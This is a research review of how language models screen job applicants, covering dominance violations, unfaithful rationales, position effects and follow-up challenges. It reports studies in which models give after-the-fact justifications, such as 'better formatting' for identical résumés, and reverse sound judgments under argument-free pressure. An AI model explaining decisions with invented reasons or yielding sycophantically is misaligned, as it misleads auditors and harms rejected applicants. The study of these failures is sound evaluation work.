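# How language models explain rejecting a stronger applicant and accepting a weaker one when shown both cases

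## Dominance violations in applicant screening and the question asked afterwards

In applicant screening, the first stage of hiring, a reader compares each application with the job description and decides who advances. Employers now often use a large language model for this, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many employers use general-purpose models without adapting them to the task. The model returns a verdict and, if asked, a few sentences of reasons.

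A model that reads applicants one at a time can reject one person and accept another who is worse on some job-relevant criteria and better on none. This can go unnoticed because the process doesn't compare the two files. An auditor who notices can show the model both files and both decisions and ask it to explain. The model may correct itself, stand by its decisions, or give a new reason. It is hard to know whether any of these answers reveals the reasons for its original decisions.

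### The payroll case

Suppose a company advertises for a payroll clerk with two years' experience and preferably a payroll certificate. Applicant A has four years' experience and the certificate, while Applicant B has three years' experience and no certificate. Their files are otherwise equal. The model judges each applicant without seeing the other (separate evaluation). It rejects A for "insufficient payroll depth" and accepts B for "solid payroll background".

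One applicant dominates another by being at least as good on every job-relevant attribute and better on at least one. Castleman and colleagues define this using sets. For a given job, they divide everything a file can contain into relevant attributes and irrelevant ones, such as names and unrelated hobbies. If R(A) is the set of relevant attributes that A has, then A dominates B when R(B) ⊂ R(A). The subset is strict, so A has every relevant attribute that B has and at least one more.

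That definition works for a certificate, which a person either has or lacks. For graded attributes, such as years of experience, A dominates B if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every relevant attribute i and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one. The two definitions agree if we treat "at least three years" and "at least four years" as separate attributes, since A then has both and B has only the first.

A dominance violation occurs when the screening model accepts the dominated applicant and rejects the dominating one for the same job. Castleman and colleagues hold that any rational screener, human or automated, must prefer the dominating applicant. They also stress that dominance is sufficient but not necessary for preferring one applicant to another. In many pairs neither applicant dominates, and the definition does not determine which one should be preferred.

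### Why weighing many factors does not excuse it

Screeners usually practise holistic weighing, which means judging an applicant on many factors together, with no fixed rule for combining them. This makes many rankings defensible. For example, if a third applicant, C, has six years' experience and no certificate, a screener could rank A above C by valuing the certificate more than two years of work, or C above A by valuing it less. An outsider who disagrees with the ranking has a different opinion about what makes a good payroll clerk, but hasn't shown that the screener made a mistake.

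Between A and B there is nothing to trade off, because A gives nothing up. Let a screener give weight w₁ to each year of experience and w₂ to the certificate, and add up. A's score minus B's is

w₁ × (4 − 3) + w₂ × (1 − 0) = w₁ + w₂.

This is negative only if at least one weight is negative, meaning the screener counts a year of work or a certificate against the person who has it. If the screener ignores certificates and any experience beyond the required two years, both weights are zero and the applicants tie, so the screener accepts both or rejects both.

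The argument holds even if real judgment is not a sum. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) states the general requirement that increasing a favorable input z, with all other inputs x held fixed, never lowers the score f: f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0. Adding a year of experience to B's file therefore cannot lower its score, and neither can then adding the certificate. The result is A's file, so A scores at least as high as B and clears any pass mark that B clears. This holds however the two inputs interact, even if the certificate matters a lot for beginners and hardly at all for experienced applicants. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) sets the same requirement for language models, that adding relevant evidence to a résumé should not worsen its evaluation and removing some should not improve it.

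Systems that learn from data do not automatically follow this rule. Wang and Gupta give a toy example in which a model predicts a résumé's score from years of experience and sometimes predicts a lower score for more experience. The model has learned age discrimination from the training examples at the high end of the range and fitted noise at the low end. They found the same problem in a small neural network that they trained on 19,064 real law school records to predict who would pass the bar exam. At one admission test score, it ranked a student with a grade average of 2.7 above one with 3.5. These statistical models had only one or two numerical inputs, whereas a language model reads prose, so direct tests are needed to establish how often language models commit dominance violations. The examples do show that a system can penalise merit without anyone having built in a reason that it could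 report.

### When the stronger file can still lose

Hiring managers sometimes reject applicants for being overqualified. *Study Shows Hiring Managers View Overqualified Job Seekers as Lacking Commitment* (Wiker, 2019) describes research by Oliver Hahl and colleagues in which managers tended to doubt the commitment of overqualified candidates, and so might choose someone with less experience. Hahl acknowledges that turnover is somewhat higher among employees who feel overqualified, but says this is often because they become disenchanted with the job. He adds that managers cannot really know an applicant's commitment in advance. The pattern also differs by sex, since extra qualifications can help women of child-rearing age, whose commitment managers may doubt to begin with.

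Whether overqualification is a good excuse depends on whether more experience always counts in an applicant's favour. Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, separate attributes on which more is better, such as test scores, from attributes on which they prefer to pass no judgment, such as years in one's current position. They use rejection for overqualification as an example of unfairness in the first group, because the applicant would have done better with a worse record. An employer who believes that long experience predicts an early departure has in effect moved experience into the second group, at least above some level, and then A does not dominate B. That position is legitimate if the employer takes it before seeing the verdicts. It looks weak for the payroll post, since the gap is four years against three and the advertisement prefers the certificate.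 It also fits badly with the model's explanation, which cited A's insufficient depth.

Some language models seem to have picked up the managers' habit, though weakly. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They restarted the reasoning at each sentence to measure how far that sentence moved the share of yes answers. Their summary lists remarks about a candidate being too senior among the most common that pushed towards a no, but the figures for single résumés are smaller and more mixed than this suggests. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the yes rate by 2.7 percentage points on one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by about one point on three others. On another résumé, the remark that the candidate was bilingual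 in English and Spanish lowered the rate by 5.9 points, which concerns about commitment can't explain.

An apparent violation may also arise because the auditor has missed something. The payroll case depends on the two files being otherwise equal, and real files never are. B may know the company's software, or A's file may show a long unexplained gap. If the model responded to a relevant point that the auditor left off the list, neither file dominates the other and there is no violation. Castleman and colleagues acknowledge that their clean division into relevant and irrelevant attributes is an idealisation. Like Roy and colleagues, they reduce the risk of unlisted differences by making one file from another. They start from a résumé that meets the stated requirements, then delete a required qualification or add a preferred one.

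In one of Castleman and colleagues' pairs, one file listed a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models called the candidates equal. The researchers count this as an error, and it may well be one. But the qualification was a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", so a careful reader could decide that the work history already met it.

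The same request can also bring different verdicts by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Macar and colleagues ran each of their prompts 100 times and picked out eight on which the answers varied; on these, 46% of the answers were yes on average. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports steadier verdicts from six models judging customer support dialogues. Agreement across three repetitions of the same request ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and five of the six models reached 0.85 or more.

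Suppose a model would accept the stronger applicant, A, in 60% of runs and the weaker applicant, B, in 40%. If it reads each file once, independently, it will reject A and accept B with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, even though it favours A overall. A single pair of verdicts therefore can't show whether the model has a settled preference for B or the result was chance. If it was chance, there is also little reason behind the result for an explanation to describe. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines the crux of a decision as a sub-question on which a model's repeated runs disagree and which may change the conclusion. The study found that the cruxes a model names in advance have little relation to those that emerge from its runs.

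Finally, the model may have misread a file. It may read four years as four months, or overlook the certificate. Roy and colleagues asked four models to mark individual qualifications as present, absent or unclear. All four reliably detected a preferred qualification that the researchers had added, but they detected the removal of a required one in between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of cases. This suggests that a model is more likely to credit B with a qualification missing from B's file than to miss A's certificate.

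### Faithful reasons and correct ones

A model's rationale is the set of reasons it states, in ordinary language, for a verdict. A rationale is faithful if it reports what actually produced the verdict, whether or not the verdict was right. Researchers distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the steps that led to the output.

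A faithful explanation can also be incorrect. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), following earlier work, notes that the process behind a decision may be flawed. An accurate report of a flawed process will contain the flaw. If the model read A's four years as four months, then "insufficient payroll depth" is a faithful rationale for a wrong verdict. If the model read the file correctly and something else decided the outcome, such as A's name or chance, the same rationale is unfaithful, and a reader can't tell the two cases apart from the wording alone.

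Comparing two applicants helps because a faithful explanation should also apply to similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by checking whether reading the explanation makes an observer better at predicting what the model does with related inputs. Someone who took "insufficient payroll depth" at face value would predict that an applicant with three years and no certificate also fails, but B, who fits that description, passed.

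Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also judge faithfulness on pairs of questions. They flag a pair when no single stable rule could produce both answers, even if each piece of reasoning looks sound on its own. They call this standard behavioural faithfulness and treat it as necessary but not sufficient for an accurate account of the model's internal computation. The payroll pair fails such a test on the facts in the files. It might pass on the facts as the model read them, so the inconsistency alone does not prove the first rationale unfaithful.

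### The follow-up and its possible answers

The follow-up is a later question that shows the model both applicants and its two verdicts and asks it to explain the verdicts. This changes the task, because the model now evaluates the applicants side by side, with the outcome it has to explain already in the prompt. The question also hints that something may be wrong.

The first of these changes could matter even if nobody mentioned the verdicts. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) studied how a model scores freelancers one at a time, and also had it rank them in groups of three to check whether its decision logic changed. Side-by-side evaluation also creates the risk of a position effect, a change of verdict caused only by the order of the applicants. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second.

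The answers fall into four kinds.

| Answer | How it might run in the payroll case |
|---|---|
| Correction | "A has more experience and the certificate. I should have accepted A." |
| Defence of the verdict | "A's payroll experience lacks depth, and B's is solid." |
| After-the-fact criterion | "B's experience is more relevant to a company of this size." |
| Declared tie | "Both meet the requirements, and the decision could have gone either way." |

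The model can correct the inconsistency by accepting A or by rejecting B as well, but only accepting A fits easily with an advertisement that asks for two years. If the model instead declares a tie, its answer is consistent with dominance only if the extra year and the certificate count for nothing, which contradicts the stated preference for the certificate.

An after-the-fact criterion is a reason for distinguishing the applicants that appears in the follow-up answer but not in the first rationales. It may be true, false or impossible to check. Castleman and colleagues found false ones in a related setting, where some models choosing between equally qualified candidates acknowledged that the two were equal, then justified a choice by "better formatting" even though the résumés were formatted similarly. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a similar pattern in geography questions, where a model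 reasons from hemispheres when asked whether one place is south of another but does not apply that standard when the question is reversed. An answer can also combine different kinds of explanation, as when a model concedes that A is stronger on paper but adds a new reason for preferring B.

### Sycophancy in both directions

Sycophancy is giving the answer the questioner seems to want instead of the one the evidence supports. When a model is asked to explain its decision, sycophancy can lead it to reverse the decision or defend it, depending on who asks and how. The question "Why did you turn down the stronger applicant?" implies that the decision was wrong, so a sycophantic model will reverse it. If a personnel officer writes "A has complained; please set out why our decision was sound", the same model will defend the decision, adding a new criterion if the original reasons are inadequate.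 *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists both behaviours among the forms of sycophancy: openly endorsing the user's position, and abandoning a well-founded position under pressure that brings no new information.

Not every reversal is sycophantic. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) define sycophancy by three conditions: a cue from the user, a shift in the model's response towards that cue, and a resulting loss of "epistemic integrity", which includes grounding in evidence, scrutiny of premises and consistency. They exclude shifts that respond to new evidence. The follow-up question does provide new evidence, because the model had not seen B when it rejected A, and B's file shows that it applied a lower standard to someone else. A model is right to reverse for this reason, but it may give the same verdict in identical words if it reverses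 because the question sounded disapproving.

A third possibility is that the model had no firm view to abandon. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) examines how conformity varies with the model's own uncertainty, and a verdict that came out at 46% yes takes little pressure to reverse. According to *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), one common way to isolate the questioner's effect is to vary the user's expressed stance while keeping the task fixed. Here that would mean showing the model the same two files and verdicts twice, once in a tone that suggests the user expects a reversal and once in a tone that suggests the user expects a defence.

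The distinction matters in practice to the rejected applicant. Roy and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act may entitle people affected by such decisions to an explanation, and an employer who has to give one may well ask the model again. A could then receive the second answer as the reason, though the model wrote it after the complaint, in reply to a question that already named the outcome.

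## Screening tests in which one applicant is known to be stronger

The follow-up requires a model to compare two files, and some models may do that badly whether or not anyone mentions an earlier verdict. If a model often prefers the weaker of two files, we learn little about its first decision from its sticking with B. If it almost always picks the stronger one, we should expect it to switch to A even when nobody presses it. Tests that show a model both files without any verdicts therefore give a baseline for the follow-up. Castleman and colleagues, whose definition of dominance the payroll case borrows, ran such a test on more than a thousand pairs of résumés.

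### Building pairs with a known answer

They took 186 job descriptions, under 25 job titles, from the recruitment site Greenhouse. Most were for technical or sales jobs. A language model split each description into required and preferred qualifications, which together counted as the relevant attributes for that job. It then wrote a base résumé that met every requirement and had none of the preferred extras. Deleting k randomly chosen requirements gave a weaker version, and adding k randomly chosen preferred qualifications gave a stronger one, with k equal to 1, 2 or 3. In terms of relevant attributes,

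R(weaker) ⊂ R(base) ⊂ R(stronger).

Dominance then fixes the right answer for every pair.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a set of résumés, because a model may favour text it wrote itself. The researchers read a sample of 80 pairs and removed four with minor errors. They also removed pairs that differed by fewer than 120 characters. These removals changed no model's score by more than 0.03.

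The payroll pair is harder than it looks under this scheme. A's fourth year of experience is on neither list, so A beats B by one listed qualification, the certificate, and k = 1.

Nine models compared the pairs. Each prompt contained both résumés in random order, the job description and a warning not to favour the first candidate. The model had to justify its choice in a sentence or two and then answer "first", "second" or "ABSTAIN", the last of these if the two were equally qualified. Castleman and colleagues call their main measure criterion validity:

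validity = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[P(c⁺, c⁻) = c⁺].

Here S is the set of pairs, c⁺ and c⁻ are the stronger and weaker résumés in a pair, and P is the model's answer. The bracket equals 1 if the model picked the stronger résumé and 0 otherwise, so validity is the share of pairs the model got right. An abstention counts as an error, and a model that guessed on every pair would score 50%.

The table gives validity by the number of qualifications separating the two résumés. The lower figure in each range comes from the résumés that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote. The last column gives the share of each model's errors in which it chose the weaker applicant instead of abstaining.

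| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Errors that chose the weaker applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | 16% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 65% |
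| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 6% |

### Wrong choices and refusals to choose

When the two applicants differed by three qualifications, most of these models nearly always chose the stronger one. When they differed by one, no model reached 95% accuracy, and Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance. For the median model, 93% of errors were refusals to choose and 7% were choices of the weaker applicant.

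Multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of its errors that were wrong choices gives a rough estimate of how often it picks the weaker applicant. The estimate is rough because the error shares pool all values of k. GPT-5 failed on about 13% of pairs with a single difference, and about a tenth of its errors were wrong choices, so it picked the weaker applicant in between 1% and 2% of these pairs. Llama 3.3 70B failed on about half of them but picked the weaker applicant in only about 3%. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the test, which picked the weaker applicant in more than a fifth.

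A declared tie is more informative when the model rarely declares one between unequal applicants. Castleman and colleagues also built pairs with identical qualifications but different wording and different names or group memberships, for which abstaining is correct. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 abstained on 98% of the equal pairs and 4% of the unequal ones, so a tie from GPT-5 is good evidence that it found no difference worth acting on. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96% of equal pairs and 26% of unequal ones. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on only 18% of equal pairs, so it usually chose one of two equally qualified applicants.

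The kind of qualification also mattered slightly. Average validity was 85% when the résumés differed in an educational credential and 81% when they differed in a soft skill such as curiosity. It fell to about two thirds when the difference appeared only in the summary at the top of the résumé. In one such pair, the stronger candidate's summary mentioned a passion for new internet technologies, and six of nine models called a tie. I suspect many recruiters would also have called it a tie.

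The results held up reasonably well on other material. Validity dropped by an average of 6 points for nurse practitioner jobs, and by 9 points when the researchers added or removed qualifications in real résumés posted on Reddit. On the real résumés, the models mostly abstained more often. GPT-5, for example, was right on 87% of the software engineering pairs and declared a tie on the other 13%. Rewording the prompt hardly affected GPT-5, but one rewording lowered Gemma 3 12B's score from 96% to 69%.

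Based on these figures, a capable model facing the follow-up should usually choose A, sometimes declare a tie and seldom insist on B. This may be too optimistic, because an auditor asks the follow-up only about pairs the model has already got wrong, which are probably harder than average. A model that missed A's certificate because it was in an odd place in the file may miss it again with B's file alongside. If the follow-up offers no tie, the model must also choose A or B where it would otherwise abstain, and Castleman and colleagues note that many deployed systems prohibit abstaining. Their models also had no earlier verdict to defend. If models often defend their earlier verdicts in follow-ups, poor comparison of the files is unlikely to be the main cause, at least for the better models.

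### Judging one résumé at a time

The original verdicts in the payroll case came from evaluating each applicant separately. There is less evidence about how well models do this, and the results are worse. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented six candidates for each of 17 occupations: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They had models score each résumé in a separate request, with nothing carried over from other requests, and then compared the scores. Six small open models gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 55% to 78% of pairs. The remaining pairs include ties, which counted as failures, so the weaker candidate did not score higher in all of them.

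Chen and Xiao then changed the presentation of each résumé but kept the facts fixed. They padded it with redundant phrases, turned bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose, or scrambled the layout as a faulty file conversion might. Between 29% and 46% of the pairwise results changed. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because a move from a tie to a narrow win counts as a change and some pairs joined candidates of equal standing. Still, they suggest that a dominance violation can arise from ordinary differences in presentation. If A's file converts badly and B's converts well, A can lose points for a reason unrelated to payroll, and a rationale citing "insufficient payroll depth" would not reveal that.

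One model, Llama 3.1 8B, appears in both studies. It ranked the stronger candidate higher in 62% or 78% of Chen and Xiao's pairs, depending on the prompt format, and chose the stronger résumé in 64% to 81% of Castleman and colleagues' pairs. The studies used different résumés, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that seeing both files helped this small model much.

Roy and colleagues compared several forms of judgment on the same résumés. They used 14 jobs from the Indian labour market, in information technology, law, healthcare operations, medicine and education. For each job, they made seven weaker versions of a baseline résumé by removing every combination of three required qualifications, and seven stronger versions by adding every combination of three preferred ones. With the baseline, that makes 15 résumés per job and 210 in all.

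Four open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, judged these résumés in six ways:

- accept or reject
- a grade from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a checklist of individual qualifications
- a choice between two résumés, with ties allowed
- a ranking of four résumés

MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B each judged every résumé 20 times. The next table shows in how many of the 14 jobs each model's average judgment fell, as it should, after the researchers removed required qualifications.

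| Model | Accept or reject, one removed | Accept or reject, three removed | Score, one removed | Score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

Removing qualifications lowered models' scores far more often than it changed their accept-or-reject verdicts. For a backend software engineer, MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé a mean score of 72.0, compared with 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed and 81.2 when three preferred ones were added, but it accepted every version every time. Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated each model's acceptances from its rejections. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, below the mean score of even the weakest version, and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B.

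A model that accepts everyone treats A and B alike, so this bluntness does not produce dominance violations. But Roy and colleagues' fitted estimates do include a few small reversals. For a mid-level backend engineer, removing the evidence of automated testing raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by about 2 points and Nemotron-3-Ultra's by 0.7. For a hospital operations manager, adding experience with a hospital information system lowered MiniMax-M3's score by 1.8. The estimates come without margins of error, and chance could account for the reversals, which would matter only to applicants close to the pass mark.

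Names sometimes changed scores much more. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the Indian surname groups they compared. But GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. It had given the full version 85 under both names. The researchers picked out this example after the fact, so it can't establish a bias against either surname. Still, the 23-point gap between résumés that differed only in name is wider than the 12.5 points MiniMax-M3 deducted for three missing requirements.

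The intended ranking was not always obvious to people either. Roy and colleagues asked specialists to compare the baseline with edited versions, with the changes highlighted, and 79.6% of the 186 judgments matched the intended ranking. Some answers counted as model errors may therefore reflect a defensible reading of the job.

Outside hiring, *OptimismBench* (2026) tests stronger models on a related requirement, that probability estimates be monotonic, meaning that they should not move the wrong way as a relevant quantity increases. On the English questions, Claude Opus 4.6 broke this rule in 29% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 33%. Neither broke the rule that two things together cannot be more probable than one of them alone, so a model can evidently follow one consistency rule while breaking another.

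### The order of the files

The order in which a prompt presents two applicants can affect which one a model chooses. Roy and colleagues found that the stronger résumé gained an advantage from coming second of 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker one was then more likely to win. This does not strictly follow, because the models could also declare a tie, but a strong preference for the second résumé would have this effect. In the rankings of four résumés, the strongest one also did best when it was listed last.

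Nemotron-3-Ultra's answer could thus look like a defence of the original verdict when an auditor lists A before B, and like a correction when the auditor swaps the files, though neither answer would depend much on the applicants.

The position effect can favour either the first or the second item. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to general tasks, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer shown first on 72% of the tasks. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) reports that models comparing persuasive messages tended to favour the second one regardless of content, so the researchers had the models score each message separately instead of comparing them directly.

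Average accuracy can completely hide a model's bias toward one position. A model that always picks the first option will be right about half the time in either order, but never right in both orders for the same pair. *QFrBLiMa* (2026), a test of regional features of Quebec French, counts how often a model is right in both orders. Three open models managed this on only 7% to 12% of sentence pairs, and were right in exactly one order on 79% to 84%. These rates don't carry over to hiring, because telling regional varieties of French apart is probably harder for these models than noticing a missing certificate. The method still applies, because a model that favors applicant A only when the files are in one order doesn't actually prefer A.

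Castleman and colleagues randomised the order but did not report results for each order separately, though their error rates limit how large a position effect could have been. An effect strong enough to override the qualifications would produce a wrong choice in about half the pairs it affected, and GPT-5 made wrong choices in under 2%. It is unclear why Roy and colleagues' more recent models did so much worse. The warning against favouring the first file may have helped in the earlier study, or the models may differ.

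### When scores and comparisons disagree

Research on models as judges of other models' answers has compared separate and side-by-side evaluation more directly. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had models score answers one at a time and also compare them in pairs. Let Sx and Sy be the separate scores of answers x and y, and let C be 1 if the model prefers x in the comparison, −1 if it prefers y and 0 for a tie. The two methods conflict when

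(Sx > Sy and C ≤ 0) or (Sx < Sy and C ≥ 0) or (Sx = Sy and C ≠ 0).

The conflict ratio is the share of pairs for which this holds. On a five-point scale, it was 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o, 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37% for Llama 3.2 3B.

These figures include ties as well as reversals, so they are not rates of reversal. If two answers each score 4 out of 5 and the model prefers one in a comparison, that counts as a conflict, even though a slight preference between two good answers is reasonable. Wang and colleagues also ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the results differed, so some of the conflicts are caused by position effects. Conflicts became less common when the researchers replaced the five-point scale with a 100-point one, which supports their view that coarse scores lose information.

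Accepting or rejecting is the coarsest scoring scale. If we score rejection as 0 and acceptance as 1, A scores lower than B in the payroll case, and the follow-up conflicts with those scores if the model now prefers A or declares a tie. This is a stricter kind of conflict than two equal scores followed by a preference, and the published ratio does not measure how common it is.

Coarse scoring can hide a difference the model can detect. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the possible scores, and 59.8% of the pairs tied, compared with 3.9% in direct comparisons. Agreement with the reference ratings, counting each tie as half right, was 60.5% with scoring and 80.6% with direct comparison.

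When scoring answers separately, GPT-5 gave equal scores to both answers in 3,662 pairs where the reference ratings favoured one. Shown both answers together, it picked one in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with similar reference ratings to 94.1% for pairs whose ratings were far apart. So GPT-5 could often identify the better answer by comparison even when its separate scores were equal. A model that corrects itself in the follow-up may have benefited in the same way from seeing B's file.

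A direct comparison can also produce a winner from almost nothing. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were both good and ran each comparison 50 times. The two models' separate scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on average on a ten-point scale, but the models still picked winners, and not always the same ones. Yagubyan measures this with a flip rate,

flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common result) / (number of runs),

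which averaged 13.6%. On 28% of the tasks it exceeded 20%, and on one it reached 56%. The order of the answers varied between runs, so position effects contribute to these figures. It took 11 runs on average for a majority vote to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability.

Landesberg's and Yagubyan's results are compatible if the size of the real difference determines which effect is stronger. Comparison would then reveal a difference that the scores blurred when one answer is clearly better, but turn a faint or passing preference into a verdict when the two are nearly equal. Dominance does not guarantee a large gap. The applicants in the payroll case differ by only one certificate, so either effect could be the stronger one there, and one follow-up answer would not reveal which.

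### Judgments within one call and across calls

A follow-up answer usually contains a new verdict and a reason for it, and the two will probably match. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) give reason to read little into that match in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They showed six models 500 exchanges between users and AI systems, along with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. An exchange that breaks any one rule should count as breaking the whole set. In one call, the model judged every rule and then decided whether the exchange broke the set. In other calls, it judged a single rule at a time.

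When a model gave all its verdicts in one call, its overall verdict almost always followed from its verdicts on the individual rules. When the verdicts on individual rules came from separate calls, the overall verdict conflicted with them in roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges for sets of two rules, and in 40% to 80% for the full set of 57. In one example, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the full set.

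Part of the increase arises because separate calls give a model more chances to report a violation wrongly. If it did so 1% of the time on each of 57 calls, 1 − 0.99⁵⁷, or about 44%, of exchanges would have at least one false report. But the surrounding text also changed how the models applied the same rule to the same exchange. When Liao and colleagues compared the verdicts rule by rule, between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, nearly always towards leniency in the full set.

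Although rules differ from applicants, the follow-up has the same structure. The model writes its new verdict and its new reason in one call, so the two are likely to agree even if neither matches what happened in the first call. A tidy explanation of why A should have won, or why B deserved to, is therefore weak evidence about the original decision. Asking the model to work through each point explicitly may not help either. When Liao and colleagues forced their models to do this, three became more consistent across calls and two became less consistent.

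Other applicants in the prompt can have a similar influence. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two nurses. One had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the other had the reverse. The models became more likely to choose the first nurse when the prompt included a third candidate with two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care, whom only the first nurse beats on both. The effect appeared in nearly all of the six occupations tested, and warning the models about it did not remove it. It cannot arise when the prompt contains only A and B, but an auditor who adds a third file to the follow-up for context may change the answer.

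### Which models the evidence covers

Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. Castleman and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges in *TrustJudge* and in Yagubyan's study are no newer, and results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are mainly of historical interest. Roy and colleagues' study dates from November 2026 but covers only open-weight models. Liao and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, but not on résumés. No published test of this kind appears to cover GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

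Castleman and colleagues found that larger and newer models generally chose better, so the latest models may well pick the stronger applicant more reliably than the table suggests. It is harder to guess whether they have also become consistent between judging applicants separately and judging them side by side, and Liao and colleagues' results with fairly recent models give some reason to doubt it.

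### Separating the format from the challenge

The follow-up adds the second file, but it also reveals the verdicts and may hint at disapproval, so a changed answer has several possible causes. A simpler version of this problem arises in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which studies how models rate the feelings that outcomes produce. The models rate each outcome alone, in sequence with their earlier ratings visible, or all together in one list. The researchers caution that using one list changes the form of the answer as well as the comparison, and that the form alone could spread the ratings out.

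The obvious check for the payroll case is to show the model both files in a fresh call, without mentioning any verdict, and to repeat this several times in both orders. If the model picks A, a switch to A in the follow-up may come from the format alone, not from sycophancy or from reconsidering the first decision. If it picks B, it may defend B in the follow-up for the same reason. Based on Castleman and colleagues' figures, GPT-5 would choose A or declare a tie in about 99 of 100 pairs like this one before anyone had questioned its judgment.

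## Experiments that challenge a model's earlier answer

When someone questions a model's judgment, its next answer depends on more than the two applicants' files. Researchers have studied this mainly with quiz questions and pairs of chatbot responses, not with job applicants. They let a model answer, send a second message that disputes or misreports the answer, and record whether it changes. Some answers would change anyway, by chance or because the second prompt differs slightly from the first. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) studies models that judge pairs of responses, and it therefore distinguishes a baseline judgment z⁽⁰⁾, a neutral-control judgment z⁽ⁿ⁾ and a judgment after a challenge z⁽ᶜ⁾. A flip occurs when z⁽ᶜ⁾ ≠ z⁽⁰⁾, and the neutral control indicates how many changes to expect without a challenge.

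### Telling a model that it chose the other option

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifteen models from eight providers choose the better of two chatbot responses and explain the choice. Each model judged 200 pairs from a public dataset of conversations with human preference labels. The model then received one of three follow-up messages in the same conversation. The first calmly told the model it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that response stronger. The second reported the choice correctly, but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The third, a control, only reported the choice correctly.

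Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. Under explicit pressure, from a message that contained no argument, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. This median covers only thirteen models because a coding error had mixed the false attribution into the pressure message for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Models that could tell what they had chosen abandoned that choice when somebody preferred the alternative, and Wu concludes that they were complying, not losing track of their choice.

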